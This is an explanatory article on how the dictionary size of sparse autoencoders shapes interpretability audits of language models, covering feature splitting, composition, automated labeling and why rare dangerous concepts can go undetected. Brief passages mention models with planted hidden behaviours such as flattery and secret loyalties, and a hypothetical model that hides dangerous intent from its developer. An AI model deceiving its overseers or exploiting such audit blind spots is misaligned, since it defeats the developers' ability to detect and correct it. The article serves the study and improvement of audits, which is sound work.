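# Choosing the granularity of explanation in interpretability audits of AI models

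## What does an auditor see inside a model, and what does granularity mean?

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal activity for capabilities or aims that tests of its outputs might miss. That activity consists of long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, so auditors rely on tools that break it into units people can recognise. Whoever builds such a tool decides how many units it will have. Granularity is how finely those units divide the model's activity.

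In an invented example, two auditors examine the same language model as it answers the same question. The first uses a tool with a few thousand units, and one labelled "chemistry" becomes active. The second uses a tool with several million units, including separate ones for fertiliser, explosives and nerve agents, and the nerve agent unit becomes active. The model is identical in both cases, but the first auditor notes a chemistry question and moves on, while the second raises an alarm.

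In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) read the same layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with three tools, which had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. One unit in the smallest tool responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. One unit in the largest responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge alone.

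### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Activations are hard to interpret one entry (one "neuron") at a time because single neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

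The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions and gives each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. A space of a thousand dimensions fits at most a thousand directions at right angles to each other. If the network represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, so measuring one concept also picks up traces of others. The overlap does little harm when few concepts are present at once.

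*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the smallest possible case, in which the activation is a single number. The network adds 1 to it when one concept is present and subtracts 1 when another is present. A positive value indicates the first concept and a negative value the second, and this rule fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each concept appears independently in 1% of texts, that happens once in 10,000 texts, and the rule recovers about 99% of the variation in each concept. A linear reading, which can only multiply the number by a constant and add another, recovers 50% however rare the concepts are. What an observer finds in an activation therefore depends partly on how they read it.

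### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few active units out of a large set. The units are called latents and the set is called a dictionary. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, slightly simplified, it has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

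$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, and $f(x)$ is a list with one number for each latent. The encoder compares $x$ with a stored pattern for each latent (a row of $W_{enc}$) and adds an offset from $b_{enc}$, which sets how close the match must be. The function $\sigma$ turns weak or negative results into zero. A latent fires when its number is above zero. The decoder multiplies each firing latent's number by that latent's direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), sums the results and adds a constant, $b_{dec}$, to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

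Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as more latents fire or as they fire more strongly, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some designs drop this penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest latents. The last term appears only in certain designs, for example to bring back latents that have stopped firing. No term refers to meaning or danger. Researchers hope that if a dictionary rebuilds activations from few latents, those latents will match concepts. They often do, but the training does not require it. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) therefore uses "latent" for the unit and "feature" for the human concept it may capture. Many other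 papers use "feature" for both.

Two numbers in this procedure control how fine the description is. One is the dictionary size, or width, which is the number of latents. Whoever trains the SAE sets it in advance. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a single layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that the number of latents that gave the lowest loss rose with the computing budget. About 65% of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, so dictionary size is not a count of what the model represents. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size "subjective" and advise trying several sizes on the task at hand.

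The other number is L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. All three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had an L0 below 300, so the description of one token averaged fewer than 300 entries, even though the largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest.

L0 may have a correct value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time, and trained SAEs on them. With L0 set to 11, the latents matched the concepts. At 18, many latents were still right but others mixed concepts together, and at 5 every latent was affected. The faulty dictionary with an L0 of 5 had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the correct one (4.88), so a low error does not show that L0 is right. Because nobody knows the true number of concepts present in a real model's activations, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect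 sign, the average overlap between the directions that latents write. They consider it better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. In two small language models, the evidence suggested an L0 of around 200, whereas many publicly available SAEs have values under 100. An auditor who downloads a ready-made dictionary accepts somebody else's choice of both numbers.

### How a latent gets its label

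Training gives latents numbers but not names. When there are millions of them, another language model writes the names. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, an explainer model received 40 short passages on which it had fired, with the relevant tokens highlighted and their strengths listed, and wrote a brief description. A scorer model then used the description to try to distinguish passages that activate the latent from passages that do not. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labeling a million latents costs $200.

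The choice of passages also affects how granular a latent's label is. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples often produces narrow labels that fit those examples but miss the rest of what the latent responds to. Examples drawn evenly from weak to strong can produce labels too broad to be informative. The same latent in the same dictionary might be labeled "nerve agents" under one sampling rule and "toxic substances" under another.

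The choice of counterexamples matters too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) asks one language model for a one-sentence description based on up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range, then has a second model test the description on separate articles. The test includes random passages and harder ones, on which the latent does not fire but a latent with a similar direction does. An auditor needs the harder passages because almost any chemistry-related label will separate nerve agents from random web text, and only the harder passages can show whether it separates them from pesticides.

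High label scores deserve some suspicion. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests for 500 latents of the small model GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts latents and their labels. In these tests, a language model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Passages where the latent was inactive usually carried more marks than passages where it was active. A rule that was given the number of marks on the inactive passages, but not the label, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label.

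The labels did contain some information, however. Chen cut passages at random points and had a scoring model predict where latents would fire. Its predictions correlated with the actual firing at 0.331 when it had the real labels and at 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. Chen showed that one can learn little about a label from the level of its score, but did not show that published rankings of latents are wrong. An audit report that quotes a label score should also quote the score for shuffled labels.

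A good label doesn't show how many relevant cases a latent misses. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of relevant cases on which it fires. If 20 of 1,000 passages concern nerve agents, and a latent fires on 12 passages, 10 of them about nerve agents, its precision is 83% and its recall is 50%. An auditor who reads only those 12 passages will find the latent convincing but won't see the 10 relevant passages it missed.

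Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this gap in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model passages that activate a latent, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how often the latent fired on the new passages. In a dictionary with a million latents for the open model Gemma 2 2B, they looked at 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not seem to be the cause, since human judges rated 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine activating passages. These failures are a minority, but a safety audit may well depend on a single latent.

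Granularity depends on more than dictionary size and L0. An SAE is usually trained on activations from one layer, and a concept may be easier to find at another. An auditor may look at latents token by token or pool them over a whole turn of conversation, which works better for topics and plans than for single words. An auditor may also analyze groups of related latents instead of individual ones, so a large dictionary can still give a fairly coarse description.

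### What an audit asks of latents

How much these choices matter depends on the task. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish discovering unknown concepts from acting on known ones, and count explaining a model's outputs as a kind of discovery. For audits, it helps to treat explanation as a separate task, because it starts from a behaviour that someone has already observed and requires evidence about causes.

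A ready-made list of latents is most obviously appealing in the search for unknown problems, because the auditor cannot name the target in advance. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 56 models with planted behaviours, which are hidden behaviours that researchers train into a model so that they can score audit methods. Examples included flattery and secret political loyalties. An AI agent played the auditor. Its SAE tool displayed the 50 most active latents at each token, at one layer, for 50 general prompts, after a filter had removed positions where the latents shared no theme. The SAE helped little on any type of model. Across all models, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied text openings for the model to continue. This is a poor result for SAEs, but it reflects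 one way of displaying latents to one agent and does not isolate the effect of dictionary size.

Linear probes are a strong alternative to latents for detecting a known problem. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of one concept. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no tasks in which classifiers built on latents did not outperform classifiers built directly on the activations. They point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original. An auditor who uses a probe still chooses the granularity when choosing the labelled examples, because a probe trained on "dangerous chemistry" is a different detector from one trained on "nerve agents".

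Explaining a behaviour requires more than correlation, because a latent can fire whenever the behaviour occurs and still play no part in producing it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a concept, from its presence in the activations up to a full account of the computation, and a successful probe supports only the lower grades. To show that a latent contributed to a behaviour, an auditor has to change the latent's activity and check whether the behaviour changes as expected.

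Audits also differ in what they look for. Some look for capability, meaning what a model can do, such as give correct instructions for making a nerve agent. Others look for intent, meaning what the model aims to do, such as get those instructions to a user while hiding this from its developer. A latent that fires on text about nerve agents is not direct evidence of either, because a model also has to represent the topic to refuse a request for instructions. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about deception, distinguishing knowing about lies from being able to lie and from actually lying. It is a separate question whether single latents represent intent at all.

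The burden of proof is also much higher for reporting that something is absent from a model than for reporting that it is present. An auditor can show that a model represents nerve agents with one latent that has high precision and a label that survives testing. Showing that a model lacks a capability or intent requires prompts that would bring the concept out and a dictionary with a high-recall latent for it. The concept must also lie in the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs, and the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were guaranteed to cover only 65% of the variance. A linear probe can also miss concepts that are present. It does badly on two concepts that share one number, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating a low probe score as proof of absence. The first auditor in the invented example is in an even worse position, because a dictionary with one latent for all of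 chemistry has no latent whose inactivity would be evidence about nerve agents.

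## What happens to the features when the dictionary grows?

An auditor whose dictionary has one latent for all of chemistry can train a larger dictionary on the same activations and look there for a nerve agent latent. In the larger dictionary, some broad latents split into narrower ones, some separate latents combine into composites, and some new latents match nothing in the smaller dictionary. Splitting and new latents can supply the detail the auditor wanted, but composition can remove a latent the auditor was relying on, because a concept that had its own latent may now be spread over several.

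### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. Their main example was base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart, since one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to a row of spaces. They then decoded the passages on which each latent fired most strongly, and only the third latent's passages contained ordinary readable text in encoded form. The researchers had not been looking for different kinds of base64, and nothing in the smallest dictionary suggested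 that they existed.

Split latents can also differ in their effect on the model's predictions. One latent in the smallest dictionary fired on "the" in mathematical prose and raised the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384 latents, a version for machine learning texts raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and a version for abstract algebra raised that of "quotient" and "subgroup". Latents both split and merged from one dictionary size to the next, so the refinement did not form a tree.

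Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that an unlimited dictionary would return. If so, a small dictionary would be a less specific summary of a large one, and the choice of size would matter less than it seems. Some cases fit this conjecture well. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found a single weekday latent in a dictionary of 768 latents for GPT-2 Small, and separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in one of 49,152. The direction of the weekday latent was close to the average of the directions for the individual days.

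A larger dictionary can divide a continuous quantity into smaller pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers artificial activations that lie on a circle, and dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 latents. Each latent covers an arc of the circle, and adding latents lowers the loss slightly by making the arcs shorter. A circle has no natural number of arcs, so the number of latents here reflects the size of the dictionary, not the data. Latents used this way may also be unavailable for rarer concepts.

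Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme artificial case. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents, even though the concepts behind the data had no finer structure. The work they describe also reports splitting in GPT-2 Small, but they found no study showing that those split latents play distinct causal roles. An auditor who sees one latent split into five therefore can't assume that the model distinguishes five concepts.

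### Composition

Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with colours and shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and every input has one of each. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary of nine can instead have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

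Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the sparsity penalty determines which has the lower loss. If the penalty counts active latents, it is two for the six-latent dictionary and one for the nine-latent dictionary. The nine-latent dictionary also has the lower penalty if the latents' strengths are summed instead. Suppose the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each concept is present at strength 1. Two separate latents then give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The activation for a blue square has length √2, so a single latent pointing in the same direction gives a penalty of about 1.41. A dictionary limited to six latents cannot cover all nine combinations this way, which is why composites become more common as dictionaries grow. Ten colours and ten shapes would require either 20 separate latents or 100 composite ones.

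The nine-latent dictionary has no latent for blue. An auditor looking for blue would have to find the latents for "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" and pool them. By analogy, a large dictionary might contain one latent for nerve agents in news reports, another for nerve agents in chemistry lectures and a third for nerve agents in fiction, but none for nerve agents in general. Each of the three would look specific and could have an accurate label.

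Composition is a problem for the "true features" conjecture. In the example, the model represents colour and shape separately, and the dictionary combines them only because of the penalty used to train it. In this case, the narrowest latents are further from the model's own units than the broader ones are.

### New latents and the stitching experiment

Leask and colleagues wanted to know how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much repeats a smaller one. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, with each doubling reducing it by less. L0 rose only from 35 to 44, while the number of latents grew 128-fold.

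Their method, stitching, moves latents from one dictionary into another and measures what happens to the reconstruction. It starts by looking for counterparts. For a latent in the larger dictionary with direction $w_i$, they computed its highest cosine similarity to any direction $v_j$ in the smaller one:

$$s_i = \max_j \frac{w_i \cdot v_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. Leask and colleagues called a latent "novel" if its value was below 0.7 and a "reconstruction latent" if it was above. In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) had no match in the dictionary of 768.

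They checked this division by adding each of the 1,536 latents to the smaller dictionary, one at a time. A latent that carries missing information should lower the error. A latent that repeats existing information should raise it, because the reconstruction then contains the same thing twice. Bussmann and Leask give the counts:

| Latents in the larger dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
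| No match in the smaller dictionary (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Match in the smaller dictionary (879) | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 unmatched latents to the smaller dictionary at once reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterpart in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". On tokens where the "make sure" latent fires, error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 higher for the larger one. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction was missing much of the information about "make sure", which no broader latent captured.

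The matched latents have to be swapped instead of added. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents with a similarity above the threshold, then replaced each linked group's latents in the smaller dictionary with those from the larger one. These swaps usually reduced the number of active latents. They could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 by alternating additions and swaps. Some latents in the larger dictionaries matched several in the smaller one, as "blue square" would match both "blue" and "square".

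The 43% figure depends on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. About a third of the matched latents also lowered the error, so the threshold does not cleanly separate new latents from old ones. The appropriate threshold was 0.4 for two dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B. Retraining probably explains only a small part of the result, since dictionaries of equal size matched on 94% of their latents in the same GPT-2 experiments.

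Latents with similar directions do not always fire on the same tokens. Leask and colleagues found that similarity in direction and similarity in firing agreed closely above a cosine of 0.5 for the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries. But Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found two latents in one dictionary with a cosine of 0.74, which the 0.7 rule would count as a match. One fired 316 times, on "the", and the other fired 57 times, on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only seven times. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proposes comparing latents by their activity, recording how much of one latent's activation corresponds to each latent in the other dictionary. An auditor who says that a latent "also appears" in another dictionary should state whether that means similar direction or similar firing.

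### Taking latents apart with a meta-dictionary

If large dictionaries contain composites, it should be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-dictionary, a sparse autoencoder trained on the directions of another dictionary's latents instead of on the model's activations. They trained a meta-dictionary with 2,304 units on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, and about four units were active for each latent.

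The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into units for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether such decompositions made sense more generally, the researchers gave a language model the labels of the units active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's label from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

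The units also resembled latents from small dictionaries trained directly on the model. When Leask and colleagues replaced each unit's direction with the nearest one from a dictionary of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-dictionary became only slightly less accurate. This supports the view that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents in smaller ones.

However, the meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain something specific to Einstein that the listed parts do not capture. Ordinary splitting would also produce shared parts, since latents for Monday and Tuesday would both contain a weekday component. The Einstein case is better evidence of composition because its parts come from unrelated categories, but it concerns how a dictionary's directions are built and doesn't establish that GPT-2 assembles its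 representation of Einstein from those parts.

How far latents decompose depends partly on the training method. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares ordinary dictionaries with nested ones, whose first part must also work alone as a smaller dictionary. At the largest size tested, meta-dictionaries explained 55% of the variance in the ordinary dictionaries' directions and 42% in the nested ones'. As the dictionaries grew, the shared structure increased in the ordinary ones and stayed about constant in the nested ones.

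Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, addressed the problem more directly by training a dictionary and a meta-dictionary together and penalising latents that the meta-dictionary could easily rebuild. This lowered Levinson's measure of entanglement between latents by 7.5% on GPT-2 Large. Substituting the reconstruction for the real activations raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary dictionary. The improvement is modest and doesn't remove composites.

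Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size yields canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Stitching showed that small dictionaries are incomplete, and many latents in large ones can be broken down. Increasing the size fixes the incompleteness but makes the second problem worse.

The experiments covered two language models, and the largest dictionary had fewer than 100,000 latents, while the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. Leask and colleagues say that their methods do not identify the right dictionary size for a given task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Their evidence is strongest against the idea that training ever larger dictionaries of the usual kind will find such units.

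### Why the training objective breaks up hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves that an optimal dictionary cannot contain one latent for "dog" and another for "labrador" if "labrador" fires only when "dog" does. Such a pair would suit an auditor well, because people naturally organise concepts in hierarchies. The proof applies to an idealised version of the training loss, in which the penalty depends on the latents' total strength.

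Suppose the "dog" and "labrador" latents write directions at right angles, and a labrador activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. If the labrador latent instead writes the sum of the two directions and the dog latent does not activate on labradors, the reconstruction and the number of latents stay the same, but the penalty for a labrador falls to 1.41. The saving disappears only if the two directions are identical.

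Dorrell's general condition applies to any two latents, A and B, whose directions form an angle θ. Take all the tokens on which A is silent, and for each one calculate

$$\frac{b - \bar{b}}{\bar{b}}$$

where $b$ is the strength of B on that token and $\bar{b}$ is its average over all tokens. In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest of these values. Let A be "dog" and B an unrelated latent for "outdoors" that fires at strength 1 on 10% of tokens, sometimes without a dog. The values are then −1 when "outdoors" is silent and 9 when it fires. Since −cos θ always lies between −1 and 1, any pair of directions is allowed. If B is "labrador", it is silent whenever "dog" is, and the only possible value is −1. That requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must write the same direction.

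An optimal dictionary can avoid this in two ways. It can replace a "dog" latent with separate latents for labradors, poodles and other breeds, which is feature splitting. Or it can keep a "dog" latent that does not activate on labradors, which is feature absorption. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". In both cases the latents become mutually exclusive, and the dictionary no longer contains the hierarchy even if the model represents it.

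The theory also implies that splitting doesn't naturally stop at individual concepts. Whenever two latents fire on the same token, a single latent aimed at that token's activation would incur a smaller penalty, if the dictionary has room for it. With enough latents, an optimal solution has one for every data point. Fewer are enough if several data points lie in the same direction from a central point, or so close to it that the penalty outweighs the benefit of encoding them. Otherwise, only the number of latents and the strength of the penalty limit splitting.

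Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an existing dictionary for GPT-2 Small. The 3,700 sufficiently active latents make about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition on English Wikipedia or the kind of web text used to train the dictionary. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active every time a certain grammatical latent was. Auditors often examine text that differs from the dictionary's training data, so relations between latents that held during training may not hold in an audit.

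Real training may not reach the optimum that the theory describes. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data with known, nested concepts. No run recovered the full set of concepts, and none merged nested concepts in the way the theory predicts for optimal solutions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in every run, but the latents mostly pointed well away from the true directions, and about ten times too many were active. Dorrell's GPT-2 result is more encouraging, but it tests necessary conditions, which a dictionary can satisfy without being optimal. The theory explains a pressure towards splitting but does not predict which latents a particular training run will produce.

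### When one parent is cheaper than its children

A strong sparsity penalty can push the other way and favour a single broad latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive the point at which this happens in a simple model of a parent concept, such as fruit, and its children, such as apple, banana and pear. Each child's direction is the parent direction $v$ plus a part of its own:

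$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

The directions $v$ and $r_i$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so $\alpha$ measures how much the children differ. When $k$ children are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, which is $kv$ plus an $\alpha r_i$ for each child. Each active latent adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$.

A dictionary with a latent for each child reconstructs this activation exactly and pays $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent latent pays $\lambda$ once but loses everything specific to the children, which adds a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is at least as cheap when

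$$\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

for two or more children. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and three children present, which gives a threshold of 0.375. With a penalty of 0.3, separate latents cost 0.9 and the parent costs 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05, so the children stay separate. With a penalty of 0.5, separate latents cost 1.5 and the parent costs 1.25, so the parent wins. The threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.28 for ten. If only one child is ever present, separate latents are always cheaper.

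In this model, similar concepts that often occur together are the easiest to merge. Nerve agents that appear side by side in lists would be more likely to be merged than agents that texts discuss one at a time. Dictionary size doesn't appear in the formula, so an auditor who enlarges a dictionary but keeps a heavy penalty may still get the broad latent.

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean this merging, in which a general latent replaces specific ones. Most researchers use the term for the opposite fault, in which a specific latent takes cases away from a general one. A claim that a design "reduces absorption" can therefore refer to either fault.

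The formula predicts the switch accurately when its assumptions hold. In calculations for 30 artificial settings, the switch occurred at a penalty within about 5% of the predicted one. When Zhang and colleagues trained dictionaries, the results matched the prediction to within one step of sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had 16 children each, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for what was specific to the children. The theorem compares only the two pure strategies, but real dictionaries can mix them.

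Evidence from a language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues examined word families in Pythia-160m, a small open model, and expected families with a higher threshold to lean less towards the parent direction. Their preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, but they had predicted −0.6 or lower. They traced this to differences in family size, developed a new measure on 50 families and then tested it unchanged on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Adding parent directions to the model's activations had the same median effect on its predictions as adding child directions, so the experiment could not separate a parent's role from a child's.

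### Are there smallest units?

Features that keep splitting and composite features that can be decomposed again both raise the question of whether there is a smallest unit that an auditor could aim for. Zhang and Wang argue that what counts as smallest depends on the purpose. They define an atomic interpretable unit as one to which an explanation assigns responsibility directly, without dividing it further. Whether a unit is atomic therefore depends on the set of concepts used in the explanation. "Nerve agents" could be atomic in an audit of whether a model has learned about chemical weapons, but too coarse in an audit of which agents it has learned how to make.

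Once that set of concepts is fixed, the dictionary can have a right size. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts must leave some concepts out or use single latents for several concepts, while one with more latents than concepts must leave some latents unused or have them duplicate others. Zhang and Wang accept that the number of concepts and the level of detail at which people can check them are both difficult to certify for a real model, so their account clarifies what an auditor must specify but does not supply the number.

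It also shows why a larger dictionary is not necessarily finer. The latents for "the" and for possessives are an example of what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, in which latents with different firing conditions write nearly the same direction. Adding either direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in very similar ways. In such cases the dictionary splits up the contexts in which a direction is used, but the effect on the model stays much the same, so counting latents would overstate how many separate things the model can do with them.

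Units might still exist in the model's weights even if dictionaries of activations do not find them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces and trains the split so that few pieces matter for any one token. The method had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 per token. That could mean the model has a definite number of parts, but unused capacity is weak evidence for this because most of the latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were also inactive. The pieces also don't fully account for the model. With only the pieces the method marked as important for each token, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its original training.

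## How can a dictionary of the wrong size miss a dangerous concept?

An auditor can miss a rare dangerous concept if the dictionary is too small, because the concept may have no latent of its own. A dictionary that is too large can also hide a dangerous concept, since the latent with the right label may not activate on some of the relevant cases because narrower latents activate instead.

### Rare concepts and dictionary size

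Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. Coverage was worse in the smaller dictionaries. The smallest, with 1 million latents, had no counterpart for a group of earthquake latents found in the other two.

To find out which concepts get a latent, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Each concept had a one-word name with few other meanings. They ran the model on a prompt that named the concept, took the five most active latents on the last token and had a language model label them. A human rater then judged whether any label specifically identified the concept. The researchers also counted how often the name occurred in text similar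 to the dictionaries' training data.

Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once on 10 million tokens. The relation held for all three dictionaries, which gives these approximate thresholds:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
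|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The relation implies that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. Templeton and colleagues expect the necessary training data to grow in proportion, because each latent needs a minimum number of examples. The computing required depends on the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would rise about 7,000-fold. The researchers estimate that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing than training the model itself.

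An auditor could miss the latent even in a dictionary of that size. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens. An auditor who discards latents that never fire on such a sample would almost certainly discard the latent for that concept.

The billion-latent figure is an extrapolation far beyond the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, and it is based on common nouns. A plan to hide information from a developer has no one-word name whose frequency can be counted. Some dangerous topics are common enough to have a latent already, such as developing biological weapons, which had one in the largest dictionary. The relation is most worrying for the details within such topics, which texts mention much less often than the topic itself.

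### What the reconstruction leaves out

A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of others. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City. An auditor might similarly find the concept of nerve agents through latents for chemical weapons and for organophosphorus compounds. But the auditor would have to know which combination to look for, and automatic labels describe latents one at a time.

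Anything the latents miss goes into the reconstruction error, also called dark matter, which could hold up to 35% of the variance in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Even a low error would not rule out a missing concept. Suppose a concept appears on one token in a billion and accounts for a tenth of the variance in activations there. A dictionary that omits it loses about one part in ten billion of the total variance, which is too little to notice in any reconstruction score.

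Some of this error probably consists of concepts that the dictionary has no latents for. If the model represents a concept as a direction and no latent adds that direction to the reconstruction, the concept's contribution stays in the error, where a linear formula applied to the activation can recover it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) found that such formulas could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size. The unpredicted half contained fewer features that the dictionary had not learned, and dictionaries trained on it were worse. It still accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activation.

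A bigger dictionary would not necessarily remove all the error. Shi and colleagues attribute part of it to imperfect training, including latents that never fire, and part to structure that is poorly suited to a sparse dictionary for a single layer. In one analysis they review, the curve that best fit the error levelled off above zero, for reasons that remain unclear. An auditor with labelled examples can at least train a linear probe on the error vectors. If the probe succeeds, the model represents something about the concept that the latents do not account for.

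### Dictionaries for a single domain

Auditors often have particular dangers in mind, so they can train a dictionary on text from the risky domain, where the relevant concepts are much more common. Suppose nerve agents come up once in a billion tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of a collection about chemical weapons. If the relation between frequency and dictionary size also holds for dictionaries trained this way, one with about 10,000 live latents would have an even chance of containing a latent for nerve agents.

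Templeton and colleagues' result may not carry over to dictionaries trained on specialised text. They trained their dictionaries on text much like the model's own training data, so they could not tell whether what matters is how often a concept appears in the dictionary's training data or in the model's. Specialised text changes only the first. If the concept was too rare in the model's training data for the model to represent it clearly, a better dictionary will not help.

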